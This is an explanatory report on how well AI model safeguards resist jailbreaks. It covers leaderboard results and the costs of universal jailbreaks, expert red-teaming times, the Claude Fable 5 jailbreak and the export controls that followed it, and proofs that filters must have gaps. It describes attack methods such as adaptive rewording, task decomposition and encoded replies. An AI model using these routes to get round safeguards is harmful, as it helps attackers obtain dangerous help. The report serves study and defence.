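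The 75% threshold is also stricter than it looks, because FAR.AI's judge misses some real jailbreaks. If the judge erred as often here as in its validation test, a combination would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The true counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher, and a jailbreak that worked on most requests to Claude or GPT could have fallen short of the threshold.

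A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that changes its prompts in response to the model's replies. This rules out the rewording attack from *Twenty Queries* and the automated search that the UK's AI Security Institute used against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Such attacks need a new search for each model, which would have cost too much at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed prompts rarely succeed. The zeros therefore come from a static test and are least informative about attackers who adjust their prompts after refusals.

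### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated its prices of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro by dividing the amount it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These averages imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. By the same measure, a universal jailbreak of Grok for cyberattacks cost $24, according to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The post also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. That overstates the result, because the count includes any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

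The other price is the estimated cost to one attacker who screens each combination before testing it fully. Let c be the average price of a query and s the share of combinations that pass the screen of eight requests. Let N be the number of combinations, and W the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test of 103 requests. The estimate is

c × (8 + 95 × s) × (N / W) × R

where R is at least 1 and corrects for near-duplicates. Suppose a query costs five cents, a tenth of 1,000 combinations pass the screen, 20 pass both tests, and R is 1.5. The attacker would send about 1,300 queries and pay about $66.

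Excluding biology, the actual estimates range from $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok's $206 estimate, for cyberattacks, is more than eight times the simple average. An attacker who skipped the screen and fully tested every combination would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

Finding the jailbreak takes far more than a few prompts, but once finished, it works on the first attempt for most requests in the domain. The prices don't include the attacker's time or any accounts lost to bans.

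When no combination works, the team sets W to 3 and reports the resulting cost, $14,200, as a lower bound. The figure is almost the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker screens first, so it isn't an estimate of the cost of breaking Claude or GPT in particular. It is also an average, so some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one among the first hundred they tried.

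The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the threshold for a universal jailbreak and several other assumptions, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two cost far more.

### A minimum standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques reliably gets detailed help in the five domains. A model that meets the standard may still be easy to jailbreak in other ways, but competitors have already shown how to fix the weaknesses that would make a model fail.

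Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. If they are right, the other companies could catch up without a scientific breakthrough. Until they do, an attacker whom Claude refuses can take the same request to a model with weaker defences. FAR.AI suggests that governments could buy only AI systems that meet the standard.

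A fixed list of techniques becomes a weaker test once developers know what is on it, because training on those attacks can remove the weaknesses they exploit while leaving similar ones in place. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report so they could fix the problems, and it plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

The leaderboard also uses only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques.

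### How long experts need

Using fixed prompts, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship. But red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), who adapted their attacks, found one when they tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It worked on every harmful request OpenAI had supplied, and also when the model was acting as an agent over many steps. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

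UK AISI measures a defence by how long AISI's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model for help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

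Part of that fortyfold increase arose because the experts found and applied a publicly known technique against the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model. If someone published the new technique, the next attacker might need only minutes instead of the experts' seven hours, at least until the developer blocked it.

The experts also had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it internal policy documents, the safety monitors' reasoning, and versions of the model without some protections. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately. An outsider would probably need longer and might lose several accounts.

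Progress has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests that this is because companies have built extra monitoring for biology, and because a subject with fewer harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In a public red-teaming competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. UK AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. FAR.AI likewise found that four highly capable models differed enormously in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

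### What the developers report

Developers test their own models with attacks that FAR.AI left out. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could continue for 400 turns and return to an earlier point whenever a safeguard blocked it. SC Media reported that the attacker succeeded on 5.4% of cybersecurity tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test either, so a model can resist every fixed prompt and still fail often against an attacker that adapts.

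Anthropic described the tasks behind the 56.6% as mostly simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, so the figure doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 would help with most real cyberattacks. Anthropic said it hadn't yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex, realistic tasks. In a public bug bounty for Fable 5, people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal ones.

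OpenAI's largest recent improvement is in the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, but the most likely explanation is that the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol blocked much of what the model would have answered. Because GPT-6 Astra refuses more requests itself, less depends on those classifiers.

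OpenAI also retested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses hadn't returned, and used its newest automated red-teamers to attack the model. The company reports that the model is more resistant in both long and short conversations. On difficult requests from real users and human red-teamers, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

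Each company chose its own attacks and scoring, so Anthropic's 5.4% and OpenAI's 8.5% aren't comparable. These figures and FAR.AI's from July also don't cover later releases such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

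Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of Amazon's report, the government placed both models under export controls on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

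Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. It called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The company later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

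If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing in these cases that they couldn't get elsewhere. The results don't show how much it could have helped with harder problems. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but the company had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

Anthropic says the jailbreak unlocked only requests within a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a disguised harmful request is less likely to pass. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may unlock requests in the margin without unlocking the dangerous ones. The margin includes requests to find software flaws that other models can also find, which Anthropic considers low-risk. The dangerous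 requests it tries to block include finding flaws that other widely available models would miss and writing exploits and malware.

The exploit code in Amazon's report is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic's list of Fable 5's safeguards puts exploit development in a higher-risk group that the classifiers should block. Anthropic defends this part of the case by arguing that weaker models could easily write the same code.

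The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would stop variations on the technique. The classifier also causes more false refusals. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. At that point, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, so its result of zero applies to the strengthened version.

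Officials seem to have disagreed about how much a jailbreak should matter. Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that the administration demanded a complete fix, which security researchers called technically impossible. They warned that such a rule would stop the release of every leading model, and proposed controlling access and keeping logs instead. AISI's record supports the researchers, since it had found a universal jailbreak, which is much worse than the one Amazon reported, in every system it tested. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the same Commerce Department that imposed the controls, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

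The government's caution was also reasonable. Officials had to act before anyone outside a few companies knew how broadly the technique worked, and the model behind the safeguards was unusually dangerous. Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 was its most capable model on cybersecurity tasks, and that Fable 5 performed no better than Opus 4.8 on them only because its classifiers sent such requests to the older model. A serious failure of the classifiers would have given users cybersecurity capabilities beyond those of Opus 4.8.

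Anthropic later relaxed part of the restriction. According to its safety report for Fable 5.1, the safeguards aim to block the same risky exchanges as before but allow some searching for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders need to do every day.

### How severe is a jailbreak?

Neither side in the Fable 5 dispute had an agreed way to say how bad the jailbreak was. When Anthropic brought the model back, it proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

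- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
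- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets zero.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

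Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would rate at or near the bottom of the scale, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic was under government restrictions when it proposed the scale, and the first criterion favoured its side of the argument. The criterion is still sensible, since blocking help that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody, but it makes the severity of one company's jailbreak depend on how well other companies defend their models. The draft leaves unclear whether jailbroken models count as existing tools. If they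 do, a jailbreak of Claude would score low when a jailbroken Grok gives the same help.

The assessment of a model's defences also depends on who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have an incentive to play down the jailbreaks that outsiders report. Researchers face different reporting rules at each company and confidentiality agreements that can keep them from publishing. They may also break a company's terms of use just by testing its model. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, and the article reports that even established organisations struggle with the process. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 and promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. Under its proposal, however, the developer would still judge the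 jailbreaks of its own models.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's draft as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a common scale long used in software security. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Those criteria closely match the first three in Anthropic's draft.

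## Could any defence be complete?

The US administration reportedly wanted Anthropic to block every jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which security researchers called impossible. Several mathematical results support the researchers by proving that any defence of a certain kind must have gaps, but the proofs rely on assumptions that real systems may not meet. The proofs also don't show how hard those gaps would be for an attacker to find.

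### Can training make a behaviour impossible?

Safety training usually makes harmful replies rare without ruling them out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this isn't enough, because some prompt can make a rare behaviour likely again. They describe a language model as a mixture of a bad component and a good one:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

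The bad component might represent what the model learned from harmful sources in its training data. Its weight before any prompt is α. The model's probabilities can be written in terms of two components, even though developers don't build models out of two parts.

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. Text that is more typical of the bad component counts as evidence for it:

odds of bad component = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

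Suppose α is 1 in 1,000, so the odds in favour of the bad component start at 1 to 999. Suppose also that each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one, so each sentence doubles the odds. After ten sentences the odds are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even, and after twenty they are over 1,000 to 1. If better training cut α to one in a million, the attacker would need only ten more sentences to reach even odds.

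The general theorem gives a prompt length that is always enough. Let β be a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Behaviour is scored from −1 to 1, and the bad component never averages above some negative score. A prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can then bring the whole model's average score to within ε of that level, or below it. In the example, β is log 2, or about 0.69. With ε at 0.1, about 15 sentences are enough.

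Some common precautions only force the attacker to write a longer prompt. If the developer adds standing instructions, the extra length needed is roughly proportional to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the system generates n replies and picks the best, the attacker needs another (log n)/β sentences, which would be ten sentences for 1,024 replies in the example.

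The prompts in the proof come from the bad component, which a real attacker can't access. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead took prompts from a copy of a Llama 2 chat model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. About three sentences from the copy were enough to change the original model's behaviour. But the behaviours were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, and making the copy required the model's weights. The experiments therefore don't show that someone with only chat access could get dangerous help as easily.

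Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier for a prompt to single out.

The theorem depends on the evidence continuing to build up. Suppose the first sentence favours the bad component by 2 to 1, the second by √2 to 1, and each later one by the square root of the previous ratio. The total evidence never exceeds 4 to 1, so odds that start at 1 to 999 never pass 4 to 999. Wolf and colleagues prove a similar result for evidence that weakens slowly, but not for evidence that weakens this fast. The theorem might therefore not apply to a model that became more suspicious as such text accumulated.

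The theorem also doesn't cover filters around the model. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested several models with filters that used increasing amounts of computation. The measured rate of harmful replies fell at first, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a real limit, because they counted harmful replies by searching for keywords, and false alarms alone could keep the measured rate above zero.

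### Can a filter recognise every harmful prompt?

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this gap can make perfect filtering impossible. For some models, every filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish some harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

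The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open, even if many computers share the work. If the model runs long enough to open a locked request and the filter doesn't, the filter can't identify the request. Blocking strange-looking text wouldn't help, because the locked prompts in the proof look like ordinary ones.

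Ball and colleagues prove this for a model they designed to open such messages, so the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than the theorem. Ball and colleagues accept that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

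A provider can also check the reply, which must contain something harmful to be useful to an attacker. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is easy to build when harmful text is easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters concerns harm that is hard to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A filter may fail to catch such harm even if it has more computing power than the model. This proof, too, uses a specially constructed model, and its measure of harm is also specially constructed.

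Checking only the reply can also fail because the reply may be encoded. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a model that can encode its answers in any way the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded harmful reply, so a filter that must never miss one would have to block everything. They acknowledge that this proof doesn't cover checks that also examine the prompt, as exchange classifiers do.

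Probes depart further from these assumptions because they use the model's own computations. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals, and argue that a safe system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. But access to the internals doesn't guarantee success. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a defence that steers a model's activations towards states that a classifier labels safe, but claims no worst-case guarantee. The classifier learns from a limited set of examples, and activations that look safe at one layer can still lead to unsafe text.

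Rewriting prompts also has limits. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses defences that leave safe prompts unchanged and rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. A prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because the defence leaves those safe prompts unchanged, it must leave the boundary prompt unchanged too. This argument shows only that borderline prompts get through, but under stronger assumptions some clearly unsafe prompts do as well. The result doesn't rule out better training, changes to the model's design, or a defence that accepts some loss of usefulness.

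### Rules that no program can apply perfectly

Some rules are impossible to enforce perfectly, however much computing power the filter has. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some program can decide whether each text breaks the rule.

A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, but a ban on any code that would delete a user's files does not. If someone adds an instruction to delete the files at the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program breaks the rule only if the original one finishes. A perfect filter would therefore have to work out whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

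For a rule like this, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many harmless ones. But Amer and colleagues stress that this sets no minimum on the average error rate, because the mistakes may involve texts that almost never occur. Real replies also have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many possible replies. A perfect filter for a fixed rule therefore exists in principle as a lookup table, though the table would be too large for anyone to build.

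Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, reaches a related conclusion by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed system of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. Vassilev argues that any finite set of guardrails also leaves some prompt that gets past it. NIST, where Vassilev works, cites the proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating safeguards. The theorem still applies after an update, because the new set of guardrails is also finite, but updating can force attackers to start a new search. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompt.

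### When each answer is harmless

In one of Isaac Asimov's novels, robots that can't knowingly harm people are used to poison someone. Each robot performs one innocent-looking step without knowing about the others. Glukhov and colleagues argue that language models have the same weakness. A user can ask for the parts of a harmful project in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. A filter that checks one exchange at a time may classify every part correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

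Splitting a harmful task into requests that the model was never meant to refuse isn't a jailbreak, so a model that resisted every jailbreak could still be misused in this way. The method is limited because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has supplied the parts of any dangerous document, but only someone who already knew the document could assemble it from them.

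Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure what the user learns. If a user gives the correct answer to a dangerous question a probability of p before the conversations and q afterwards, the leak is

q × log(q/p)

If the probability a user assigns to the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leak is about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.02 because the user still considers the answer very unlikely.

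In a comparison of two attacks on biology questions, asking about parts of the problem leaked about twice as much information as an adapted version of the rewording attack from *Twenty Queries*, and triggered filters less often. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and answering them correctly is much easier than making a weapon.

A provider could limit the leak from each answer to some amount ε. If the answers are independent in the right sense, k answers leak at most k × ε in total. With a limit of 0.01, a hundred answers could leak as much as 1, so a provider worried about long projects has to set a very strict limit. The provider could enforce the limit by withholding answers at random. If the worst single answer would leak 0.5, a limit of 0.01 means answering only one question in fifty, and honest users would lose 98% of the model's value on those questions.

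Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general limit on how much an honest user can learn, which is tightest when the user wants the same knowledge as the attacker. They compare the problem to privacy research, where removing names from a database didn't stop people from identifying individuals by combining other details. Researchers then began to limit how much each release of data could reveal.

More recent work mostly tries to detect the combination. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They made ordinary requests for cover letters and interview answers, so the provider had to look across many conversations to notice the fraud, which is an argument for account-level monitoring.

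*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats harm in a single message separately from harm spread over several requests, and assumes that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance. It also notes that an AI agent working through a task split into parts typically does something harmful, such as accessing someone's login details, several steps before finishing. A monitor could stop the agent at that point without knowing the final aim.

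### What the theorems leave possible

Some string of characters will unlock any password-protected account, but passwords are still useful because finding the right string can take far too long. An eight-character password made of letters and digits has about 218 trillion possibilities. Jailbreaks are easier to search for, because an attacker can use a refusal to choose the next wording, while a wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one. A defender therefore can't assume that a jailbreak is hard to find just because successful prompts are rare.

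Defenders have to measure how much effort jailbreaks take, and an average can mislead. Ehghaghi and colleagues warn that the overall effort required can rise while some kinds of harmful help stay disproportionately easy to get.

Providers can also make successful attacks less likely, and sometimes put a statistical limit on how often a defence fails. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses such a limit to choose instructions for a model that acts as a filter. Its guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt, and it can fail if the mix of attacks changes. Amer and colleagues recommend that safety rules specify a tolerated error rate, a pattern of use and an attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce a certain kind of text.

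Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it sees every action an agent is about to take and can block it. A company could, for example, prevent an agent from sending email outside the company, even after a successful jailbreak. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm comes from what a person does after reading the reply. A provider can still limit that harm by controlling who has access to the most dangerous capabilities, as Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023.
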